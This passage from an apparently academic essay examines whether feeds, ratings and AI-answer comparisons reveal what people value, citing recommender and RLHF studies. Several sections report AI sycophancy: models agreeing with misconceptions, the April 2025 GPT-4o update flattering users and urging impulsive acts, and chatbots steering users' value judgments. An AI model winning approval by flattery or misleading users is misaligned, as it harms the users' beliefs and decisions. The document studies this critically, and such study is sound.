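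The researchers randomly assigned each participant a recommendation based on actual preferences, one based on ideal preferences, or an article picked at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models gave different recommendations. All of them had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to, so that the ratings would not come only from people already keen to read it. Ratings in the table are on a seven-point scale.

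| Outcome | Article fitted to actual preference | Article fitted to ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt that the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though some are small. Even the articles fitted to ideal preferences scored slightly below the middle of the scale for making readers better off. The researchers also chose the ten articles because people's actual and ideal preferences for them diverged widely, so the differences might be smaller in an ordinary feed. The researchers expect that a company with far more data could predict ideal preferences better and produce larger benefits.

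Khambatta and colleagues describe an ideal preference as one that a person desires to hold. This is nearly Lewis's formula for valuing, and it has the same weakness. A reader might ideally want to read an article of personal finance tips only because she would like to be the kind of person who reads them. She might also rate it highly because it is more respectable than the story about a paternity scandal that the other algorithm tended to recommend. Her stated willingness to pay does little to rule out these motives, since she did not actually have to pay.

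Asking a reader whether an article made her better off comes closer to asking for a judgment about reasons, because she has to think of some benefit. But the question covers only benefits to her. She may think she has good reason to read about a famine even if doing so doesn't make her feel better off.

### What people say they want in a feed

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

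Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than without it. Time spent was therefore a misleading guide to which political tweets people wanted, but the results do not show that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want.

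The chronological feed is not a pure record of considered choice either. Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2026), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, ran a five-week experiment with more than 3,000 American Facebook users and found that people are rather passive in choosing which news sources they follow. Some accounts in a chronological feed may be there only because the user once tapped a button to follow them.

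Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to observe the gap within individuals. In late 2024, they gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they naturally would. They counted each person's interactions as her revealed preferences. They then showed her eight different posts from the same kinds of source and asked her to divide ten coins among them according to how much similar content she would like in her ideal feed. They judged a post's quality by ratings of its source's reliability, and counted a participant as having a gap if she interacted with a low-quality post in the first task but gave posts of that kind one coin or none in the second.

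Participants gave high-quality sources significantly more coins but did not interact with them more. This fits the idea of a disowned desire, though the definition also covers cases that aren't disowned desires. With ten coins and eight posts, a person who divides her coins as evenly as possible gives six of the posts one coin each, so giving a post a single coin need not mean that she wants to avoid it. She may also have interacted with a post because she didn't know its source was unreliable, which would be a factual mistake and not a conflict between her desires and her judgment. And because the two tasks used different posts, she may have found one post's topic more interesting than the other's.

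The study cannot show how common the gap is, because the final sample had only 20 people and the researchers had excluded four others who showed no gap. When the researchers asked 14 of the participants how they had allocated their coins, the participants described their underlying values, such as humanitarian ideals, and not their immediate reactions. Such an explanation is better evidence of a judgment about reasons than the number of coins, although people can also invent respectable reasons afterwards. To reduce the temptation to look good, Kim and colleagues avoided labels such as "divisive" in the coin task and later had participants design a feed for an imaginary person. But what someone thinks a stranger should read may differ from what she values reading herself.

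### Choices made in a hurry

Some of what people do without endorsing it may not come from a desire. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) studied how people choose films when a stranger's name accompanies each recommendation. They randomly attached names that signalled race and gender to real reviews, so differences between the films could not explain any effect of the names. Participants picked four films. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty.

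In an experiment with 981 people, unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. Hurried participants were 3.1 points more likely to do so, which is clearly significant. Few of them can have wanted to choose films by the recommender's race. Agan and colleagues suggest that the name influenced their thinking without their intending it, much as the queue at the museum guides Igor without his weighing anything.

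They then trained one algorithm on hurried choices and another on unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same users. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than other films, while the one trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, did not confirm the effect on people. Own-group favouritism was 0.8 points without hurry and 0.5 with it, and neither figure was significant. The algorithm trained on hurried choices still showed more favouritism, at 3.3 places, than the algorithm trained on unhurried choices, at 1.9. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages away much of the random variation in human choices, so it can make a small bias visible and also enlarge it. But hurried people in this sample showed slightly less favouritism, so it is hard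 to attribute the difference between the algorithms to hurry.

The team has since planned a larger experiment. Its registration, also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan 2025), describes 1,600 white male participants choosing five films each. The experiment is designed to detect an effect of hurry of at least 2.1 percentage points. The first experiment found an effect of 1.7 points, so even the larger one could miss an effect of that size.

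The researchers found a similar pattern on Facebook. They compared the News Feed, which learns from quick reactions to friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, users reported thinking harder about whom to befriend than about which posts to interact with. In the United States, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than the user's stated interest in them would justify, while the friend suggestions showed no detectable bias. The researchers found the same difference in India between Hindus and Muslims. The two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people supply their data, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence about the effect of hurry.

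Users might have exaggerated their interest in posts by friends of another race to look unprejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about discrimination. They add that a wish to look unprejudiced should also have distorted what people said about suggested friends, where no bias appeared. The reply is reasonable, though people may find it easier to be honest about strangers than about friends.

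More careful answers do not always show less favouritism. Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each participant had rated and built a feed from the ten the person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's own, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The pool of tweets was small, though, and people might welcome civil posts by their opponents if there were more.

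Still, some people probably think they have good reason to favour their own party, and Street's theory allows this judgment to be part of what they value. Slowing people down may remove biases they would reject, such as a preference for certain reviewers' names, and leave the ones they are prepared to defend.

### Wanting, liking and valuing

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes *wanting* a thing, which is feeling drawn to seek it, from *liking* it, which is taking pleasure in it when it comes. The two usually go together, but in addiction a person can pursue a drug more and more while enjoying it less. "Wanting" in this sense is narrower than what philosophers call desire, since a person can desire to finish a tax return without feeling drawn to do it.

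In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation in people who talk to chatbots. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*, meaning inclined to express emotion, talk about itself and show interest in building a bond. They made five versions, from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

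The researchers measured liking by asking participants to rate how engaging and likeable the model was, from 0 to 100, after each conversation. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, because ratings had fallen slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the colder ones.

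The main measure of wanting was *separation distress*, how sad participants said they felt when conversations ended. It was 6 points higher for the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose over the month for everyone, somewhat faster for people with warmer models. People who had talked to relationship-seeking versions also scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in future. The month of conversations with warmer models had no detectable benefit for participants' emotional or social health.

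A behavioural test gave a less clear result. At the end of the study, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions but also fairly high for the coldest one, so relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly on average.

Liking and wanting also moved together in most participants, with both rising in 45% and both falling in 18%. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers interpret as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern.

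These results show that a chatbot's immediate appeal is a poor guide to how people will feel about it a month later. They are weaker evidence about what people valued, because separation distress rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the model, and people are often sad to lose something they value. On Scheffler's account, such sadness is one of the marks of valuing. A participant who was sorry to say goodbye may have felt a desire she did not endorse, or she may have thought the conversations had been good for her. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to ask whether she thought she had reason to continue.

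Falling enjoyment does not settle the question either, because liking something is different from valuing it. Suppose a man enjoys gossip about a colleague's divorce but thinks it shabby to listen, and does not count his enjoyment as a reason to hear more. He likes the gossip and may also want it, but he does not value it in Street's sense.

Khambatta and colleagues found that readers enjoyed articles more when these were fitted to their actual preferences, but felt that those articles had left them less well off. Ratings of enjoyment can therefore mislead. If an app asked Mara to rate each clip for enjoyment, she might honestly give high scores all night, even if the clips left her worse off.

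## What people express when they rate and compare AI answers

Mara's viewing log records what she did when nobody had asked her anything. Someone who compares a chatbot's replies is answering a question, which takes at least a moment's thought, so a comparison may be closer to a judgment about reasons than a tap on a thumbnail is. But the rater is often paid to follow someone else's instructions and took no part in the conversation.

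### From the screen to the reward model

OpenAI's language model InstructGPT is old by now, but its developers described their procedure in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. They screened candidates partly for skill at spotting sensitive content and partly for how often their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own.

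A contractor read a prompt, usually one a customer had typed into OpenAI's test page, and tried to infer what the customer wanted. She scored each of the model's answers from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes to show, for example, whether it gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. She then ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, which produced between six and 36 pairs.

The reward model learned from these pairs. If r(higher) and r(lower) are the scores that it gives to the answers the contractor ranked higher and lower, the training procedure penalised it for each pair by

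Penalty = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−[r(higher) − r(lower)])]

This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that the contractor would choose as she did. The penalty is 0.69 if the two answers score the same, 0.13 if the higher-ranked answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The formula leaves out the ticked boxes, how much better the contractor thought the winner was, and why she thought so.

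While collecting the training data, the researchers told contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. A contractor could therefore have ranked the same two answers in opposite orders in the two phases without changing her mind about anything.

When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that too many unpredictable factors were involved to say accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility. If so, the answer is poor evidence that the contractors valued vagueness on such questions.

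The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A second group, who had not been screened, agreed 77% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to explain the agreement, although shared instructions might. Ouyang and colleagues write that the preferences they collected depended on the instructions, who gave them, and the fact that the work was paid. They add that their own preferences also entered the data, because they wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room.

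### Four ways to arrive at the same click

Suppose Mara takes a job comparing AI answers. A user writes that he watches videos until two every morning and asks whether that is so bad. Answer A tells him that everyone needs to unwind and that he should be kind to himself. Answer B suggests charging his phone in another room.

| What her click expresses | Why she might make it |
|---|---|
| A liking | She picks A because she enjoyed reading it |
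| A first-person want | She picks A because it is what she would want to hear at two in the morning |
| A judgment about reasons | She picks B because the user's tiredness counts in favour of telling him something useful |
| Obedience to a rubric | She picks B because the guidelines rank practical help above reassurance |

The dataset would contain only "A" or "B". Her reason for the click is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context.

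If Mara picks B because the user is tired, she makes a normative judgment, but merely enjoying A would not involve one. Her judgment is about what an assistant has reason to say to a stranger. It is some evidence that she values treating people helpfully, and perhaps that she thinks sleep matters, but it does not show how she ranks sleep against clips in her own life.

If Mara picks B because of the guidelines, her click shows even less about her. A football referee who awards a penalty under a rule he thinks foolish still believes he has a reason to award it, because his job is to apply the rules. Similarly, Mara's click might show that she values doing her job properly, or being paid, while the view that practical help matters more than reassurance belongs to whoever wrote the guidelines.

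In practice these motives mix. Raters have to interpret words in their guidelines such as "helpful" and "harmless". *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that they have wide discretion in doing so and use it differently. It also cites experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI system, and sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it norms they thought desirable. This is a reason to expect people to reflect more when comparing answers than when browsing. If Mara knows that thousands of sleepless people will get the sort of answer she picks, she may choose B however much she liked A.

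### How the question changes the answer

If Mara is asked "Which answer do you prefer?", she can report what she liked or would want. If she is asked "Which answer is better?", she has to apply a standard, probably her employer's if it has supplied one. "What should the assistant say to this user?" is the most direct request for a judgment about reasons, although a conscientious contractor might still consult the guidelines. One set of instructions can combine these questions. In the final InstructGPT evaluations, contractors had pages of criteria to apply, but for borderline cases they were told to consider which answer they would rather receive themselves.

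These are guesses about how people would understand the questions. The best experimental evidence on wording comes from a setting much simpler than a chatbot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains a point for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then watched pairs of short drives and chose one from each pair. Two rules for choosing seem natural. One, which researchers call *partial return*, is to choose the drive that earned more points while it lasted. The other, called *regret*, is to choose the drive whose decisions were closer to the best possible.

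The rules can rank the same two drives in opposite orders. Suppose the vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. In one drive it makes three moves directly away to collect a coin, for a total of −2. In the other it makes three moves towards the destination, for −3. The coin drive's partial return is one point higher. But the best possible total from the starting point was 40, and a driver who has gone for the coin can now reach only 35, so the coin drive's regret is five points higher. Under the usual logistic formula, someone who judges by partial return picks the coin drive 73% of the time, and someone who judges by regret picks it less than 1% of the time, even though both want a high score.

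The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards one rule or the other.

- They displayed each drive's partial return or regret on the screen, without telling people to use it. With about 40 people in each group, choices shifted significantly towards whichever rule matched the number.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two numbers and to choose by it. With ten people in each group, this also worked for both rules. When people then had to compare drives in an unfamiliar game, the training carried over for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because calculating regret had tired them out.
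- They changed only the question. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards partial return, compared with "Which path do you prefer?" "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. There were nine people in each group.

In a version of the game that involved chance, the researchers asked another group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They meant the question to steer people towards a third rule, but the significant shift was towards regret. So even researchers who word a question carefully may not know what it will elicit.

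Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend such steering to get better data. In most of their experiments, it helped an algorithm learn what earned points. Training people to use partial return made learning worse in the delivery game, but the same training helped when it preceded comparisons in the unfamiliar game. They could check this because they had set the points themselves. Nobody has a comparable way to check what people value in a chatbot's replies. If a company trains raters to choose as its model assumes, any good fit between the model and their choices is partly a result of the training, so it is poor evidence that the model was right about people.

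The experiments were small, and they don't show what participants valued, because participants were told what was worth points. They do show that a person's comparisons depend on the question and the person's training as well as their aims. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that raters' judgments resemble survey answers more than observations of a stable ranking. A survey answer can be informative only to someone who knows the question, and public descriptions of preference data often reduce the question to "which is better".

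### Written principles and AI graders

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role in training, but that developers now also use synthetic data generated from written specifications or "constitutions" of how a model should behave. Their study was led from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) similarly report in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* that most companies depend heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, but complain that there is little transparency about the process.

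OpenAI has also described a mixture. It says it first trains a model on ideal responses, many of them written by people, in a passage quoted in Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company starts from the principles in its Model Spec and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to help teach models to apply them. None of these accounts gives the proportions.

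Researchers increasingly use language models to compare answers. In their review of papers on value alignment, Smart and colleagues found so many that used AI graders instead of people that they added a question about whether the researchers had consulted any humans. By 2023, Anthropic was using both people and AI for its Claude 2 model. People judged which answers were more helpful, and an AI system judged which were less harmful, according to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023).

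An AI grader's choice does not express what any user likes or wants. If the grader follows a written principle, its choice mainly reflects the normative judgment of the people who wrote that principle. Their judgment may be good, and may be more careful than that of a contractor who has already ranked dozens of answers that day. They could even instruct the assistant to serve whatever a particular user values, but the assistant would then need other evidence of what that user values.

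### Flattery and mistakes of fact

People sometimes approve of an answer for a reason they would reject if they noticed it. The best-studied example is *sycophancy*, in which a model wins approval in unwanted ways, typically by agreeing with users or flattering them.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues used comparisons that Anthropic had already collected to study whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or empathetic, and estimated how each feature changed the probability that a rater had preferred an answer. Agreeing with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

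In a further experiment, the same team prepared replies to 266 misconceptions. Some replies agreed persuasively with the user, and others corrected the misconception and explained the mistake. Five crowd workers judged each pair of replies without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 chose the reply that agreed with the user over the correction 45% of the time.

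The crowd workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride at stake. Those who chose the agreeable reply had probably just believed it. They resemble Street's creature that eats the poisonous plant, because they may well have valued truth and been wrong about which answer was true. A search engine might have helped them, though reflecting on their values would not have. The researchers had also made the false replies unusually convincing by selecting the best of 4,096 attempts, so we cannot tell from the experiment how often ordinary flattery fools people.

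It is also unclear how much sycophancy comes from preference data. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer because a user objected, but every version with later training did. In that later training, models first learn to imitate example answers, before any comparisons are used, so comparisons are unlikely to be the only cause.

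Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied people who did have something at stake. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against every poster, but on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

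They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers about half a point higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An experiment with 804 people who read about someone else's conflict gave similar results, with larger effects on their judgments.

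Training a model on these ratings would make it more flattering. The ratings show that people approved of the advice they got, but not whether they would endorse having an assistant that takes their side whatever they have done. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise sycophancy research in general for not evaluating how people perceive the answers.

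The study also raises a problem for the idea that ratings are better evidence when they come from judgment. Suppose a woman has quarrelled with a friend, and after talking to the chatbot she sincerely judges that she has no reason to apologise. She rates the advice highly because she thinks it was right, so her rating expresses a normative judgment, but the advice helped to produce that judgment. On Street's theory the judgment can still be mistaken by her own standards, for instance if she values treating her friend fairly and the chatbot left out the friend's side. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. No independent person had judged the participants' conflicts, however, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

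### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave more weight to users' momentary approval in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

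The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI had first blamed the episode on too much attention to short-term feedback.

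*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that, before the release, a few testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". The company went ahead because the update had done well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. The testers were judging the assistant as a whole, and the company had to weigh their unease against many favourable reactions.

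A thumbs-up applies to a particular answer. A man may be pleased to hear that his business plan is brilliant and think less of the assistant once he learns that it says this about every plan. The rating records only his first reaction, because his second is to a pattern across many answers. This would explain how a model could earn good ratings and then many complaints. But the people who complained may not have been the people who clicked thumbs-up, in which case nobody need have changed their mind. OpenAI was also explaining the failure after the fact, without an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

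OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who tire of praise, but not with someone who happily accepts flattery for years and would be ashamed to learn that it was flattery.

### Approval and regret

*Who's in Charge?* offers the largest body of evidence on whether people approve of conversations they have reason to regret. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations that could *disempower* a user by distorting his beliefs about reality, replacing his value judgments with the AI's, or leading him to act in ways that do not fit his values. They use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations. This definition is narrower than valuing in Street's sense, but close to what she means by a person's deeper judgments.

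Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The severe form of each kind of potential disempowerment occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe forms were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In typical cases, users asked Claude whether a partner was abusive and accepted its judgment, or had it write their romantic messages word for word.

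The team then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average. When there were signs that the harm had actually occurred, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more favourable ratings than average, but users who had acted against their own values or accepted value judgments that were not theirs gave substantially less favourable ones.

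People unsurprisingly approved of conversations that had misled them, since they didn't know they had been misled. The low ratings in the other two groups are less informative than they look. The classifier often recognised these cases because the user expressed regret, and someone who has just written that they regret taking Claude's advice is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Ratings therefore seem to reflect regret that users already feel and have come back to express, but may not reflect regret that comes later or that users keep to themselves.

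In the December sample, the classifier found signs that users had acted against their values in about one conversation in 5,500. Many of these users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. The researchers' summaries, which paraphrase users to protect their privacy, include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These remarks sound as if the users no longer endorsed what they had done. But the messages often led to rejection or a worse quarrel, so some users may have regretted only the outcome, and might not have minded using Claude's words if the messages had worked.

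People can also have good reasons to hand over a decision. Someone exhausted by a dispute with her landlord may think it wise to let Claude write the whole letter, and her thumbs-up may express exactly what she values. The researchers acknowledge that the favourable ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. They could not observe how the same users would have rated a reply that left users more of the decision.

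Finally, the team tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering replies, kept the 360 most likely to produce them, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so the preference model did not show the clear bias found in users' own ratings. One would expect this if judging by stated standards involves less liking and more judgment than rating one's own chat. But the evidence is weak, because the prompts were artificial, the AI grader was inconsistent, and users had rated whole conversations while the preference model scored single replies.

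### Who rates, and what happens afterwards

Thumbs-up data come only from people who choose to click. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that the share of potentially disempowering conversations among those rated rose during 2025, but they could not tell whether conversations had changed or only the people who rated them. For instance, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users have mistakes to report, so personal conversations may make up a larger share of those rated. Paid raters are a different group. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a demographic survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

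Comparisons from a larger and more varied group of raters would still not record the raters' reasons. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that a comparison does not show why someone preferred an answer, how strongly they preferred it, or whether they were expressing a personal taste or a view about what is good for the public. Raters also cannot ask for something that neither answer offers. The researchers examined 1,500 people's written descriptions of how an AI should behave and found that people often distinguish between what it should do by default and what it should do on request. Someone who wants blunt criticism only when they ask for it cannot convey this by choosing the blunter of two answers. Asking people for their reasons can recover some of this missing information.

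Changes in people's judgments over time are harder to capture. Sharma, McCain and colleagues could detect regret only when a user expressed it in the same conversation, and they recommend that future studies interview users and follow them across many conversations. Contractors' comparisons include no later stage. A contractor who ranks two drafts of an apology will send neither and never find out how the recipient would have taken it.

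## Asking people what they value and why

A click or a comparison doesn't record the person's reason for it. If valuing something means judging that one has reason to pursue it, an obvious remedy is to ask Mara what she thinks counts for and against watching another clip. Interviews used to be too slow and expensive for training an AI system, but a chatbot can now interview thousands of people at once, and researchers have built several systems that learn from the answers. The questions differ between systems, though, and not every answer is a judgment about reasons. Psychologists have also shown that people can confidently give false explanations of their own choices.

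### Interviews about criteria of choice

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman used GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans for *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* Each participant picked one of three difficult requests that ChatGPT might receive, such as a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, or a parent asking what to do about a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework. The participant then said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If they gave a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asked what good thing the rule was meant to protect, or what they had paid attention to when making a similar choice in their own life.

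GPT-4 tried to keep only the considerations that were not merely means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend will look for one that is open and perhaps suits an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value by the researchers' definition. GPT-4 wrote up the remaining considerations as a "values card", with a title and a short list of things to attend to, and the participant could ask for changes. Of the 500 participants, 97% ended up with a card.

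To combine the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories about people who move from one value to another. In one, somebody who wanted to instil discipline realises that the point of it was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a better route to this. Participants said whether the character had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second, which produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 arrows. They picked the winning values with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages, which gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position.

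The interview elicits criteria of choice, which are the things a person attends to when choosing. A person can attend to something without taking it to be a reason. Scanlon's computer buyer, for example, keeps noticing the features of a machine he has decided he doesn't need. The researchers mostly solve this problem by keeping only criteria that the person considers part of living well, which is a normative judgment. But participants were describing how to answer a stranger, so Mara's card might show how she thinks an adviser should treat tired people without showing what she values in her own nights. The votes on the stories are also normative judgments, but they concern fictional characters, and PageRank turns them into a ranking for the whole group. On Street's theory, Mara's reasons follow from her own standpoint, however the group ranks her values.

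The definition also excludes some judgments that Street would include. In an interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published in full, a Christian participant began by saying that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred to God and the baby feels pain and has a soul. A language model rated this as the most ideological of all the abortion answers, and the interviewer steered her towards her personal history. Yet her answer is structured as a judgment about reasons, since it cites what she believes to be facts as counting against an act. It is also some of the clearest evidence in the transcript of what she values. The final card, headed "Religious Adherence", doesn't mention the baby or the sanctity of life.

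*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that AI systems and institutions should use "thick models of value", which would represent a person's values, what justifies them and how they fit together. A preference ordering can record that a woman ranks her health above her income, but not that she wants to be healthy so that she can be present for her children. Plain text could record this, but people could just as easily enter slogans as values. The paper therefore proposes restrictions on what may count as a value. A system might exclude merely instrumental aims, require a connection with real situations and practices, look for considerations that hold up across many points of view, or check whether a new value corrects an error in an old one.

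Recording a value and its justification would come close to recording a judgment about reasons. But some of the restrictions fit badly with Humean constructivism. Edelman and colleagues want to separate what most people would recognise as legitimate values, such as love and responsibility, from tastes, fads and addictions. They compare their restrictions to a grammar, which governs how people speak without dictating what they say. Yet Ann, who values counting blades of grass above all else, could state her value in the correct form and still have it excluded because most people wouldn't recognise it as legitimate. This problem hasn't yet arisen in practice because the approach is still mostly theoretical, as its proponents acknowledge, and the moral graph is their main worked example.

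### Reflecting on examples

Many people find it easier to judge a case than to state a criterion. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that starts with cases and produces a reward model for one person. In their first study, the cases came from a simple computer game in which a blue character collects apples and rubbish on a grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner. The dialogue goes as follows.

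1. The participant names a value, such as respectfulness, and sees a few varied examples of the blue character's behaviour.
2. She decides whether each example is respectful and explains why.
3. A language model guesses which features she is relying on and suggests others that she might consider.
4. She accepts or rejects these suggestions. If they have changed her mind, she judges the examples again.
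5. The system finds the new example about which its own prediction is least certain, and asks her about that one.
6. A language model receives the whole conversation and uses it to judge further examples as she would.

In a study of 21 people, the finished models agreed with participants' own judgments of new examples 68% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. A version without the reflective dialogue scored 59%. In a second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The models scored 65% with the dialogue and 53% without it.

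Dialogue did not always work better than learning from choices alone. In the car study, a small neural network trained only on a person's choices reached 79% with 30 examples, five times as many as the dialogue needed. In the apple game, the same method with 30 examples reached only 59%. Blair and colleagues also had participants judge the test examples after the dialogue. If the dialogue had changed someone's idea of respect, her later judgments would reflect the change, and this alone would give an advantage to a model given the conversation.

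The first study elicited judgments about what makes behaviour respectful, such as that one should keep out of other people's orchards. These are evaluative judgments with reasons attached, but a person could make them expertly without caring much about respect, just as someone can admire the ascetic life without wanting to live it. The second study came closer to Street's valuing because participants judged what the car ought to do, though some of their judgments had no articulate reason. One participant attributed their judgments in several hard cases to "first instinct" or "vibes".

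Unlike these two systems, Compass asks about the participant's own habits. It is a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, designed to let people keep revising what they want from a feed while they use it (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026, *Compass*). A user types a topic and marks it "See More" or "Avoid". Compass turns this into a short description of matching videos and, if a match is uncertain, asks the user about it. If the user dislikes a video, Compass may suggest a new topic to avoid, and it occasionally summarises what the user has been watching. To steer the feed when too few recent videos match a "See More" topic, it finds matching videos, then watches and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm will recommend more of them. It can also insert wanted videos directly and remove unwanted ones.

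Over ten days, eight people used Compass and seven used a version that left them to manage their topics on a separate page. Videos on topics users had asked to see more of made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% without it. Compass users refined their topics 11.5 times each on average, while the other group made one refinement in total. One member of that group forgot the system existed. Compass users also rated their time as better spent, but in such a small study the difference was not statistically significant.

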